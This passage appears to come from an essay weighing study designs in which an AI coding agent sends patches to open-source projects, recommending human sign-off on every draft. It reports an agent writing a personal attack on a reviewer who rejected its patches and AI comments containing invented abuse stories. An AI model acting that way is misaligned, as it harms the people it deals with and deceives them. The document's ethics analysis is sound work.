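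The lab can randomly show or remove the label in the simulation to test whether it changes decisions, then explain this to participants afterwards. In the experiment with Microsoft engineers, disclosing AI use did not bias reviews, but AI was already a normal part of work there. Volunteer maintainers who have spent a year closing bad AI patches may react differently, so the lab should recruit some.

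The designs differ most when something goes wrong. After a reviewer rejects its tenth patch, the agent might start writing an attack on them, as Rathbun did. With full disclosure, the reviewer can report the agent to someone who can stop it. In the covert study, the reviewer believes a human colleague is turning on them, and the project leader may not notice until the post is public. Permission to send patches would not cover a personal attack.

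For both live designs, the lab can prevent this by giving the agent no account and having a researcher decide whether to send each draft it writes. This takes up the lab's time instead of the maintainers', and it would meet the kernel developers' rule that an assistant must never send anything itself. But the Zurich researchers said they had checked every comment, and they still let through invented stories of abuse. The person checking therefore needs a written rule against false statements as well as one against harmful content. The lab should also publish how many drafts the researcher blocked, so that readers don't credit the agent with the researcher's judgment.

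The lab would do best to run the simulation first and approach real projects only if the researchers rarely had to block a draft. After a simulation and a disclosed trial, the covert study would mainly add data on how maintainers with little time treat an agent they take for a person. Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected would forbid contributors from using an agent that way.
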